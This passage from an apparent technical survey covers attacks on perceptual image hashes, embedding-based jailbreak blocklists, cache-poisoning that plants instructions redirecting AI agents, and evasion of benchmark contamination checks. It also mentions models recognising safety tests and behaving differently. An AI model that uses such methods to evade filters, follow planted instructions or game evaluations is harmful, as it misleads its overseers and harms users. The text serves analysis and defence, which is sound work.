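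One of the nine hashes, pHash, failed for 97 per cent of pairs. It works much like PDQ, but the nine did not include PDQ itself, PhotoDNA or NeuralHash.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer attribute their success to image hashes being mostly differentiable, which lets someone who knows the function calculate its gradients. The last step of such a hash turns a set of numbers into bits, and each bit changes only when its number crosses a boundary. Small changes are therefore visible to someone who can see the numbers, but often not to someone who sees only the finished code. The experiment supports the premise that an attacker can use gradual change to work out which way to go. The hand-designed hashes were about as vulnerable as the learned ones, so the problem is not confined to neural networks.

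In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) forced collisions in NeuralHash, which they had extracted from a Mac. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures in place of a list of hashes of abuse images. They then altered 10,000 unrelated photographs, and 90.8 per cent of these exactly matched a hash on the list.

Each photograph only had to match the listed code already closest to its own. This is easier than matching one particular code, but it is enough to set off a false alarm. At the accidental collision rate that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured for portraits, about one picture in 80,000 would match a list of that length by chance, so steering accounts for nearly all of the 90.8 per cent.

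The changes were often hard to see. The altered photographs averaged 0.96 against the originals on a standard scale of structural similarity, where identical pictures score 1. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's averages, where they report this measure, are between 0.61 and 0.76. Most of the altered photographs had some patches of colour, which Struppek and colleagues describe as sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable.

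The result matters for Apple's design because these codes were equal, not just close. Requiring equal codes removes the margin of error that a threshold allows an attacker, but NeuralHash still failed nine times out of ten. Its neural network gives an attacker usable gradients throughout, so the stricter comparison made little difference.

### Attacks with a working copy

In 2021, a program that appears to be PhotoDNA leaked onto the internet. Prokos and colleagues used it to attack the hash without relying on its inner workings. They attacked PDQ the same way, although its design is public.

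Researchers who attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ believed that neither hash was differentiable, so they estimated how to alter each image by comparing the hashes of many trial changes. In tests on 30 randomly chosen pairs of photographs, they forced a near match for up to 27 pairs with PhotoDNA and all 30 with PDQ. Each PhotoDNA attack took about four hours. An attacker therefore doesn't need a hash's formula if its output changes gradually enough to show whether an image is getting closer to a match.

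How serious these near matches are depends on the threshold. The researchers set theirs just below the smallest distance between any two of 157 unrelated photographs. For PhotoDNA, this gave 1,800, measured by adding up the differences between the 144 pairs of numbers. If the differences are all the same size, each is 12.5, and the Euclidean distance is

$$\sqrt{144 \times 12.5^2} = 150$$

Uneven differences give a larger Euclidean distance for the same total, so the threshold is roughly comparable to the 150 to 175 that other researchers have suggested, though probably a little looser.

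The same method gave PDQ a threshold of 90 bits, three times the distance its designers consider a confident match. If PDQ were ideal, a service that used this threshold to compare a million uploads with a million listed hashes would get more than a million false matches by chance. No service could operate with that many false matches, so the perfect score against PDQ is weak evidence about a system with a threshold of 30.

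Prokos and colleagues got much closer in some cases. One PhotoDNA forgery reached a distance of 342, an average of 2.4 per number in the hash, with only slight damage to the picture. With enough time, they also produced exact PDQ matches, but these had so much visible noise that a person would probably notice something wrong. PDQ therefore seems harder to attack by this method than PhotoDNA, as the researchers concluded.

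### PhotoDNA's formula

PhotoDNA lost most of the protection of secrecy in March 2026, when Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. The paper gives the first mathematical description of a function that produces the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They call the function Alleged PhotoDNA because Microsoft has not released the original for comparison.

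The function turned out to be differentiable and piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of straight-line pieces. For example, the rise in brightness from a pixel *a* to its neighbour *b* is *b* − *a* if *b* is brighter and zero otherwise. Within each piece, someone who knows the formula can calculate exactly how a change to the image will affect the hash, without trial and error.

Deryck and colleagues used this to produce exact collisions and exact second preimages, and tested them on Alleged PhotoDNA and PhotoDNA itself. Their attacks, including evasion, succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. The forged pictures looked better when the attack needed only a near match.

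This is probably the strongest evidence for the premise about feedback. The hash and its tolerance had not changed since Prokos and colleagues attacked it, but an attacker could now calculate the direction instead of estimating it. The time needed fell from hours to minutes or less, even though the new matches were exact.

The study also notes that PhotoDNA uses only the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, ignoring how that sum is divided among the three colours. This helps it recognise black-and-white copies, but an attacker can change anything the hash ignores.

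Deryck and colleagues conclude that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illegal content and that it is easy to incriminate someone by sending them a picture that falsely matches. Making such a picture now looks easy, but incriminating someone also requires a listed hash to target and a service that acts on the match without checking the picture.

### Few attempts and little visible noise

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, by Madden and colleagues, reports the opposite result. The researchers used six black-box attacks on PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash to try to make 100 photographs match chosen codes, and every attempt failed.

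Madden and colleagues set much stricter rules than Prokos and colleagues. A forged hash could differ from the target in at most 10 per cent of its bits, the average distortion of the picture could not exceed 0.1 by their measure, and the attacker had about 5,000 queries. They put the corresponding figures for the earlier attacks at a distortion of 0.19 and two million queries for PhotoDNA, and 0.42 and 600,000 queries for PDQ. They argue that almost any black-box attack will work if nobody limits the noise or the number of queries.

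The stricter threshold can't fully explain the difference in results for PDQ. Madden and colleagues also counted forged codes that differed from the target in up to 40 per cent of bits, a looser limit than the 90 bits (35 per cent) that Prokos and colleagues accepted, and found none. The difference must come mainly from the limits on queries and distortion, or from the attacks themselves.

The two results for PhotoDNA are hard to compare because Madden and colleagues counted differing bits, while PhotoDNA's codes are lists of numbers. If each of the 144 numbers in a forged code were off by one, the Euclidean distance would be only 12, an excellent match by any suggested threshold. But at least one bit in each number, or 12.5 per cent of the total, would differ, so the researchers would have recorded a failure. Their finding of zero successes against PhotoDNA is therefore weaker evidence of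 safety than it seems.

The hashes' resilience has been attributed partly to how their codes respond to changes in a picture. A very small change may leave the code the same, and a slightly larger one may flip several bits almost at random. This feedback makes an attacker's estimates of how to alter the picture unreliable, especially if the attacker has few attempts and can't inspect the hash's internals.

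A later study, *Atkscopes* (2025), provides a further test of these explanations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied semantic caches) attacked working copies of the same three hashes, with no fixed limit on distortion. They assumed that the attacker knew the target code and the threshold. With 50 pairs of photographs, they forced matches every time for PhotoDNA and PDQ and 92 to 98 per cent of the time for NeuralHash.

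Their main thresholds were loose. For PhotoDNA, they accepted a total difference of up to 3,855, and the forged codes were typically just below that limit. Such codes are at least 320 from the target in Euclidean distance, so they would not match at a threshold of 150 or 175. For NeuralHash, they accepted codes that differed in fewer than 17 of the 96 bits. Even with an ideal hash, this would happen by chance about once in 100 billion comparisons. The exact matches by Struppek and colleagues are much stronger evidence against NeuralHash.

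Zhang, Sun and colleagues also attacked PhotoDNA at the threshold of 1,800 that Prokos and colleagues had used. They again succeeded every time, in about half an hour on an ordinary six-core processor, whereas the earlier attack had taken four hours on a graphics card. An attacker's limited time and computing power are evidently a poor long-term defence, because better methods keep reducing how much of both an attack needs.

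The study doesn't show whether a limit on distortion would have stopped the attacks. At that threshold, the altered pictures differed from the originals more than twice as much as those of Prokos and colleagues did. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prioritized success and speed, and they acknowledge that better-looking pictures may lower the success rate or slow the attack.

A real attacker would face the limit on queries only if they had to send each attempt to a company's server. Madden and colleagues justified the limit by saying that companies keep their hashes secret, but PDQ has been public since 2019, Deryck and colleagues' description is public, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from recent Apple software. An attacker with a copy of the hash can make as many attempts as their computer can run, and nobody else will see the failures.

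The limit on distortion is more realistic for an attacker who wants to frame a stranger, because the stranger has to believe the picture is ordinary and keep it or share it. An attacker who only wants to flood a service with false alarms has less reason to limit it.

### Evasion

Published results agree more on evasion than on forged matches. Deryck and colleagues altered pictures so that they escaped PhotoDNA almost every time but still looked the same to a person. Zhang, Sun and colleagues evaded all three hashes with each of 50 pictures, although PDQ required the most visible changes.

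A picture altered to avoid matching its original might still match another picture on the list by accident. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested this with lists of up to 50,000 pictures. At the stricter of the two thresholds they tried for each hash, very few of the altered pictures matched anything. More matched when the lists were longer, but these were accidental matches with other pictures.

Sun and colleagues found that evasion is much harder without white-box access. Madden and colleagues call PDQ and NeuralHash robust to black-box evasion, but that conclusion depends heavily on what counts as success. The table shows how many of their 100 pictures they could alter enough to change a given share of the code, within the same limits on distortion and queries. Each figure is for the most successful of the six attacks.

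| Share of bits changed | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| At least 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| At least 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |

The researchers focus on the last row because most pairs of unrelated pictures differ in more than 30 per cent of their bits. But to evade detection, an altered picture only has to differ from the original by more than the matching threshold, which for PDQ is 30 bits, or about 12 per cent. The success rate against a real PDQ system would therefore be between 10 and 64 per cent. If NeuralHash requires equal codes, changing a single bit is enough, and the attack succeeded against at least 99 per cent of the pictures.

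The figures for PhotoDNA may overstate its weakness, because many bits of its hash can change while the numbers they encode stay close. The figures are still consistent with the white-box result.

For these three hashes, researchers could make nearly every picture they tried evade matching, at least when they had white-box access or a working copy of the hash. The earlier argument about chains of small changes proved only that *some* evasion must be possible against any tolerant matcher.

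### Replies from companies and child-safety bodies

Deryck and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, the company confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use, but the details remain confidential for safety reasons. Prokos and colleagues had earlier disclosed their results to Microsoft and Facebook.

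Microsoft still relies on PhotoDNA and has extended its use. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* describes a version that the company gave to StopNCII.org, a service for people whose intimate pictures others might share without consent. This version lets them create a hash without the picture leaving their device. This protects their privacy, and they have no reason to falsify the hash. But the service still needs the hash to match copies that someone else has altered to evade detection.

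Facebook never promised that PDQ would withstand attack. Prokos and colleagues point out that its specification warns explicitly against expecting this.

Under Apple's withdrawn plan for NeuralHash, the system would have waited until an account had several matches, then sent low-resolution copies of the matching pictures to the company for review. To incriminate someone, an attacker would have had to place several crafted pictures in that person's account and hope that the reviewers mistook them for abuse. Prokos and colleagues object that in an encrypted service, such a review is itself harmful, because it exposes private pictures that the provider was never supposed to see.

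Child-safety organisations have mostly answered criticism about surveillance and encryption instead. In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton defends hash matching on behalf of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that combats online child abuse material. He argues that the technology can't enable mass surveillance and doesn't break encryption, and that public debate routinely overlooks the scale of the abuse. IWF's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Online* introduces explanatory videos that also cover false positives and human review.

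Sexton's claim about surveillance is a fair answer to people who think that hashing a picture means looking at it, but it doesn't address an attacker who corrupts the reference list. In the campaign picture scenario, a matcher built to find abuse images would reveal who had shared a piece of political speech, at least to anyone with access to the alerts. The claim therefore holds only if the list and the alerts are secure.

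None of these sources describes a real case of someone using a crafted collision to incriminate another person, and there are easier ways to do it. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* reports that in 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations into people whose social media accounts had been hijacked. The hijackers had posted abuse material from the accounts, and automated detection had flagged it. These posts contained real abuse material, whereas a crafted collision would look harmless to anyone who opened it. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it.

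## Embedding lookups for known prompts

A lookup for known harmful prompts, like the jailbreak filter by Alanova and colleagues, compares the embedding of each new prompt with its nearest neighbours on the reference list. If the match is close enough, the lookup blocks the prompt or passes it on for further checks. The new and stored embeddings must come from the same model, according to the installation notes in vigil-llm's *Security scanner for LLM prompts*. Each model arranges texts in its own way, so comparing embeddings from different models would be meaningless.

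A trained classifier often starts from the same embeddings as a lookup, but it doesn't store the examples. Training uses thousands of labelled prompts to set weights that divide the embedding space into a harmful side and a harmless side. The classifier can therefore flag a prompt that isn't close to any single example, while a lookup can recognise only variants of the prompts it stores.

In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) tested lookups that stored both jailbreaks and harmless prompts and judged a new prompt by the labels of its nearest neighbours.

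### Why operators use lookups

The main advantage of an embedding lookup is that an operator can update it by adding one example. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety lets customers train a classifier for a new category of text, which takes at least 50 examples and up to several hours. For sudden incidents, it also offers a "rapid" option that matches text using embedding search combined with a lightweight classifier.

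TikTok uses the same technique for videos. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company can respond to a new harmful trend within a day by storing a few examples, whereas updating a classifier takes five days on average. The lookup cut the cost of handling such trends by more than 80 per cent. In three trends checked by hand, it found between 96 and 100 per cent of the videos, while the existing classifier found about 2 per cent or less. The comparison favours the lookup, which had examples of each trend when the classifier presumably had none, but an operator would want a lookup in that situation.

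*GuardrailAgent* gives a similar result for prompts. The system also checks the model's responses, and when that check catches something the input check missed, the system adds the prompt to its list. The list started empty, and detection at the input stage rose from 3 to 80 per cent after about 90 harmful prompts. Detection improved fastest against jailbreaks built from fixed templates, since their copies all mean nearly the same thing, and much more slowly against attacks with more varied wording.

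The results of a lookup are also easy to inspect. The tool in Arize's *Guardrails* records the stored example closest to each blocked prompt, so an operator who disagrees with a block can see which entry to remove. Rebuff's *Self-hardening prompt injection detector* describes another lookup tool, a prototype that stores the embeddings of previous attacks.

Lookups can be slower to run than trained classifiers. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of judging the same embeddings. A method that consults the five nearest examples took a median of 72 milliseconds per prompt, while the fastest trained classifier took 41. Both times include computing the embedding, which took about 35 milliseconds with every method.

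### Missed and false matches

Published error rates for lookups vary widely:

| Method | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup with a small set of stored jailbreaks (Arize) | 13.6% | 14.0% |
| Lookup of the single nearest prompt (Galinkin and Sablotny) | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Neural network on the same embeddings (Galinkin and Sablotny) | 13.1% | 2.4% |
| Random forest on different embeddings (Galinkin and Sablotny) | 21.9% | 0.9% |
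| Lookup of 2,400 prompts plus other checks (*GuardrailAgent*) | 6–7% | 1.6% |

Only the three middle rows share a test set. Arize used role-play prompts that resemble jailbreaks as its harmless examples, which is a hard test, while most of the harmless prompts for *GuardrailAgent* were plain requests a chatbot wrote.

Galinkin and Sablotny found little difference between a lookup and a neural network that used the same embeddings. Ahmed and colleagues found a larger difference. Their nearest-neighbour lookup missed 14.0 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 4.1 per cent for their best classifier. The lookup was slightly more reliable when it did flag a prompt. Of the prompts it flagged, 3.7 per cent were harmless, compared with 4.8 per cent for the classifier.

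Classifiers also struggle with unfamiliar prompts. NVIDIA reports that its jailbreak detector has a false positive rate of 0.42 per cent and a false negative rate of 4.35 per cent on a collection called JailbreakHub. Galinkin and Sablotny, who work at NVIDIA, reported the same rates for their random forest on that collection. But much of the forest's training data came from the researchers who compiled JailbreakHub. On another collection, ToxicChat, the forest missed 81 per cent of jailbreaks.

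If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, a lookup that flags 3.1 per cent of harmless prompts and catches 88 per cent of jailbreaks will flag about 35 harmless prompts for each jailbreak it catches. This is tolerable if a flag leads to a second check, but probably not if it leads straight to a refusal.

*GuardrailAgent* tested deliberate evasion by automatically rewording 1,440 jailbreaks, using the lookup's similarity scores as feedback. About 16 per cent got past the lookup, but only 1.4 per cent also got past the other input checks and still worked on the target model. The original prompts succeeded more often, at 4.9 per cent. The paper suggests that the rewording may have weakened whatever made the jailbreaks effective. Evading an image hash is easier, because the altered picture only has to look the same to a person, while a reworded jailbreak has to keep working on a language model.

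### Why unrelated prompts can score highly

One might expect unrelated texts to have a cosine similarity of about 0. With many embedding models the figure is much higher, because the embeddings cluster around a common direction. Suppose that the first of three numbers measures this direction and that two unrelated prompts have the embeddings

$$A=(0.8,\;0.6,\;0),\qquad B=(0.8,\;0,\;0.6)$$

Both have length one. The parts that distinguish them, 0.6 in the second place and 0.6 in the third, have nothing in common, but their similarity is still 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. More generally, if every embedding has a share *a* of the common direction, and the remaining parts of two embeddings have similarity *r*, then

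$$\cos(x,y)=a^2+(1-a^2)\,r$$

With *a* = 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 requires *r* to be only (0.8 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.44, so it is less strict than it sounds. An operator therefore can't judge how strict a threshold is without knowing how unrelated texts score under the same model.

Re-centring, which means subtracting the average embedding, removes this effect. If the average over many prompts is (0.8, 0, 0), *A* and *B* become (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), and their similarity is 0. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (2025) reports that many current models distribute their embeddings unevenly, that an attacker could shift similarity scores for many texts at once, and that re-centring reduced the effect.

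The second geometric fact is hubness, the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional data to be near very many others. A third prompt, *C* = (1, 0, 0), lies exactly along the common direction, and its similarity to both *A* and *B* is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.75, *A* and *B* do not match each other, but *C* matches both, as well as every other prompt whose first coordinate is 0.8, whatever its subject. If *C* is on a blocklist, the filter will block all of those prompts.

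A point can be a hub, the nearest neighbour of many other points, only in a space with many dimensions. If two points both have *C* as their nearest neighbour, they are at least as far from each other as from *C*, so the angle between them at *C* is at least 60 degrees. At most six such points fit around *C* in a plane, and at most 12 in three-dimensional space. In 24 dimensions, 196,560 fit, and embeddings commonly have several hundred dimensions or more. These limits show only that large hubs are possible. Hubs tend to form near the centre of the data, because a point there is closer than usual to everything else.

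Central examples can also be useful. TikTok chooses some examples from near the middle of a dense cluster, since these should match the most videos in the same trend. To guard against examples that match too broadly, Liang and colleagues also check what share of an example's past matches were correct. *Case as Judge* (2026), a design for content moderation, gives each stored case its own similarity threshold, so an operator could require a closer match for a hub than for an isolated example.

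### Attacks on semantic caches

A semantic cache performs the same operation as this kind of safety filter, but a match returns a stored answer instead of blocking the prompt. Zhang and colleagues argue that locality makes such caches inherently vulnerable, and they tested whether an attacker could exploit them.

Their attacker is an ordinary user of a shared cache who can send prompts and observe the replies, but can't edit the cache and doesn't know its embedding model or threshold. The attacker uses publicly available embedding models as stand-ins. The attack succeeds if another user's innocent question retrieves the answer stored for the attacker's prompt.

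The researchers wrote 4,185 malicious instructions and drew 50 ordinary questions from a public collection. They tested two versions of the attack, one of which used the target system much less.

| System | Innocent requests that retrieved the planted entry |
|---|---|
| Cache of answers | 83–87% |
| Cache of the model's intermediate calculations | 80–86% |
| Amazon's cloud service | 78–81% |
| Microsoft's cloud service | 87–88% |
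| Tool calls by an AI agent, cache of answers | 90.6% |

In the first system, 77 to 81 per cent of the replies to innocent questions showed the effect of the planted instruction. In the test of tool calls, in which a language model operates other software, the share of correct answers fell from 87 to 3 per cent.

The cache of intermediate calculations requires equal codes for a match, as Apple's public summary describes for NeuralHash, but this gave it hardly any extra protection. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 in the cache of answers reduced the attack's success only gradually. Replacing the language model behind the cache made almost no difference, because the attack targets the embedding model.

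Fifty questions are a small sample of what people ask, and the main experiment used a stand-in model that closely resembled the target. When Zhang and colleagues tried every pairing of four embedding models, attacks succeeded 92 to 94 per cent of the time if the stand-in and the target were the same model, and 50 to 87 per cent of the time if they differed. The main experiment used the pairing with the 87 per cent success rate, the highest rate for two different models.

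Still, it is serious that the attack succeeded in half of all cases with a poorly matched substitute model. An attacker with only black-box access should get little useful feedback, because a cache reveals little about how close a prompt came to matching. Here the attacker got that feedback from a different model. Embedding models learn to place similar texts close together, and models with similar designs and training apparently have similar weaknesses.

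### Protecting a cache

Zhang and colleagues evaluated three mitigations. The first adds a secret string to every prompt before embedding it. A secret string would completely change every digest from a cryptographic hash, but two texts with similar embeddings are likely to stay close when the string is added to both. The best version lowered the attack's hit rate by 21 percentage points for the cache of answers and 11 for the cache of intermediate calculations, so most attacks would still succeed.

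The second mitigation is a filter that excludes prompts with high perplexity from storage, meaning prompts to which a small language model assigns low probability. It needs only one extra calculation per stored prompt. The researchers compared the perplexity of crafted and ordinary prompts but did not report how many attacks such a filter would stop. Crafted prompts written in fluent language can evade it.

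Of the three, only giving each user a separate cache eliminates attacks on other users. But it also prevents users from reusing each other's answers, which is the main reason to have such a cache, so the operator has to run the model more often and store many near-identical entries.

Caches can also return wrong answers when there is no attacker. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites evidence that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily. In a test with 200 queries, *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) found that a cache using similarity alone would have reused an old answer for all 146 queries that needed a new one. Adding rules specific to the company data that the system searches prevented all 146 errors and still let the cache answer 47 of the other 54 queries.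 An operator without such rules can ask a language model to verify each match, but the extra call takes up much of the time that the cache is meant to save.

Some newer caches let the operator set an error budget, a limit on the share of wrong answers. According to *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), a threshold calibrated on early queries lets errors exceed the budget when the queries change. Attackers change them on purpose, so a cache that stays within budget on ordinary traffic may still exceed it on crafted prompts.

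*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same research group, explains why adjusting the threshold can't solve the problem. If a question that needs a different answer scores at least as high as one that the stored answer fits, every threshold that accepts the second question also accepts the first. The paper adds that a better way of comparing the embeddings may not help either, because an embedding can lose the detail that distinguishes the two questions. Its defence therefore searches the text of the stored prompt for a part that is foreign to the new question but seems to have influenced the stored answer.

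This defence blocked 82 to 98 per cent of planted entries, depending on the type of attack, even though the attacker had white-box access to the embedding model. It added at most about a tenth of a millisecond per match. Its false alarm rate was 5 per cent, which matters little in a cache because rejecting a valid match only means running the model again. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade the defence and found that prompts that got past it rarely produced the malicious answer.

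### What a false match achieves

A cache can return a wrong answer that looks like any other, whereas an innocent user refused by a blocklist knows that something has gone wrong and can try other words. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* calls a cache that returns such answers "strictly worse than no cache". If the stored answer includes an action, it can do more than misinform the user. In a demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, a user asked a financial agent about market news, and the agent retrieved a planted answer and placed an order to sell shares from the user's account.

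An attacker also has much less influence over a typical blocklist than over a shared cache. Everyone who uses a shared cache adds to its reference list by asking questions, whereas the operator normally decides what goes on a blocklist. To get someone else's harmless prompt refused, an attacker would have to influence either the list or the prompt. The high success rates of attacks on caches therefore do not carry over to a filter whose list outsiders can't affect.

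Some blocklists, however, grow automatically. *GuardrailAgent* collects prompts from public datasets chosen partly for their popularity, and nobody reviews the additions. One of its false positives was a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome. The request matched a stored "jailbreak" that, in the parts the paper quotes, is just a template for planning a trip. This was an error in the list, not a collision, so even with a stricter threshold the filter would have blocked people who used the template itself.

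## Near-duplicate checks for benchmark contamination

Test questions in the training data spoil a benchmark because the model may have memorised the answers. They can easily get there by accident, since developers train models on much of the public web, where quiz sites copy benchmark questions and papers quote them as examples.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, searched 46 terabytes of text, most of it from the web, for items from 24 benchmarks. They counted an item as contaminated if at least 80 per cent of its 50-character passages appeared verbatim in the text. In one large collection made for training language models, 28 per cent of the sampled questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 40 per cent of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test, were contaminated. The correct answer usually appeared with the question. Newer benchmarks start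 out clean but become contaminated over time. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had no contaminated questions in the older collections and 2 per cent in a web crawl from early 2025.

The effect of contamination on a safety evaluation depends on what the evaluation measures. A model that has learned the answers to a test of honesty will look safer than it is. Learning the answers to a test of dangerous abilities makes a model look more dangerous than it is, though this error is at least on the cautious side. A model that has read about a safety test may also recognise it and behave differently.

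Training on benchmark questions can greatly raise a model's score on them. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Phi-2 on half of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. After training on each question five times, the model reached 91 per cent accuracy on that half, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained without the questions. It was also more accurate on the other half, at 59 per cent compared with 42.

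Usually nobody wants a contamination check to fail. Dekoninck and colleagues think most developers are "honest-but-negligent", meaning they don't add test questions to their training data on purpose but do too little to keep them out. A few might cheat, since a high score attracts customers and investors. A cheating developer would run the matcher itself, whereas someone who uploads abuse images has to get past a matcher that another party runs. The developer could ignore what the check finds, and outsiders can't repeat the check unless the training data is public. A better matcher therefore mainly helps honest developers and researchers who study open data.

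### The rules developers have published

Most published rules look for shared text. OpenAI's rule was a shared 13-gram for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. Apart from these, the strictest rule that Dekoninck and colleagues knew of was Meta's for Llama 2, which they describe as a single shared 8-gram. Spiesberger and colleagues list the rules for nine models. DeepSeek-R1's developers used 10-grams, and several others used 13-grams. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic combined exact matching, a search for shared substrings, and a comparison of 20-grams. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a check for similar meaning, without explaining how it works.

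Developers also differ in what they do after a match. Some delete the matching text before training, while others leave it in and report a second score for the questions that had no match. The second approach is weaker because training on one half of a test can also raise the score on the other half, as the TruthfulQA result shows. Dekoninck and colleagues found average gains of 8 to 11 percentage points across four benchmarks on questions that were not in the training data.

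According to Spiesberger and colleagues, newer releases either leave out decontamination or refer to older reports. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), however, has a section on contamination that covers three benchmarks separately. One is SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The other two, CharXiv Reasoning and MMMU-Pro, contain charts or other pictures, which an n-gram check can't compare.

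Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has no separate contamination section. It includes the blocklists the company used for Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, two benchmarks on which the model can search for information. The blocklists are presumably meant to stop the model from finding the answers online during the test, which cleaning the training data would not do.

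### Deliberate rewording

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 how much training on reworded test questions could raise a model's scores. Llama 2 13B went from 55 to 86 per cent on MMLU and from 29 to 95 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A related programming model went from 36 to 81 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems on which GPT-4 scored 67 per cent. A check for shared 10-grams detected none of the reworded questions they tested.

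"Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples" proposes a two-stage check. An embedding search finds the training texts closest to each test question, and a language model then determines whether any of them is a reworded copy. The check was almost always right when tested on three MMLU subjects, with 200 pairs per subject, half of them reworded copies and half random.

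It also found reworded questions that nobody seems to have planted. Yang and colleagues found versions of 19 per cent of the HumanEval problems in a sample of The Stack, a collection of public code, and of 13 per cent in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises that an OpenAI model had written. Developers who train on text from other models can therefore add test questions to their training data without copying anything from the web.

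Dekoninck and colleagues then tested the checks against a developer trying to evade them. They assumed that the checker had access to all the training data, which is the most favourable case for detection. The search for a shared 8-gram flagged less than 1 per cent of heavily reworded questions. The language-model check flagged 12 to 50 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark, although it had caught over 97 per cent of questions with lighter rewording.

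However, rewording the questions to evade the checks also reduced the benefit of training on them. Training on the original questions five times raised accuracy on them by an average of 43 points. The gain was 15 points with lightly reworded questions and 8 with heavily reworded ones that had passed both checks. Even 8 points could be enough to put one model ahead of another in a ranking. Rewording may weaken jailbreaks in the same way.

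### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the largest search for accidental rewording. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data. They embedded all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1 per cent of the much larger web collection from the first stage, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they retrieved the closest training texts by cosine similarity, and a language model judged whether each was a semantic duplicate. A second, stronger model reviewed the pairs the first had marked as duplicates.

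Under their broad definition, a training text is a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, is to find the largest surplus of zeros over ones in any substring of a binary string. In the matching training text, the task is to find the contiguous stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The two tasks share few words, but the first is a special case of the second if every zero counts as +1 and every one as −1.

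By this definition, every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate among the texts the researchers checked. So did 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They then reproduced the published rules and measured what share of the confirmed pairs each would have removed:

| Rule | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.3% |
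| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8, plus 13-gram containment | 0.1% | 0% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These low figures partly reflect the definition of a duplicate. About 15 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates restated the test problem almost word for word, compared with 2 per cent for MBPP, which probably explains why the rules did better on CodeForces. In 63 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 per cent of the MBPP pairs, the problems were different but the same algorithm solves both. Rules based on shared text would be unlikely to find those pairs, and some developers would not call them contamination.

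The results also depend on the model used as the judge. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared the first model's decisions with their labels. The model accepted at least 96 per cent of the pairs in which both texts set the same task and at most 5.5 per cent of the pairs that were not duplicates. When the test item was only a special case of the training text, it missed 30 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 17 per cent of the MBPP pairs.

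The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds, because the judge misses more duplicates than it falsely reports and they searched only a fraction of the web data. This is convincing for MBPP, where the judge marked about 40 per cent of the pairs sampled from the closest 0.1 per cent as duplicates, far more than its mistakes could produce.

The share of problems with a duplicate is less certain for CodeForces, where duplicates are rarer. The researchers confirmed 1,150 pairs for 468 problems, about 2.5 per problem. If the two models together wrongly accepted one pair in a hundred, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicates would have a 63 per cent chance of appearing to have one. The first model accepted none of the 46 CodeForces pairs that the researchers had labelled as unrelated or loosely related, but 46 pairs are too few to rule out that error rate. The share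 of problems whose closest match was a duplicate is more reliable. It was 28 per cent for CodeForces and about 90 per cent for MBPP.

The search also found that one of Olmo 3's training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported a score. An ordinary exact comparison would presumably have found these copies, so the matching method does not explain why they were missed. The developers have since corrected the error.

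### What training on duplicates does to a score

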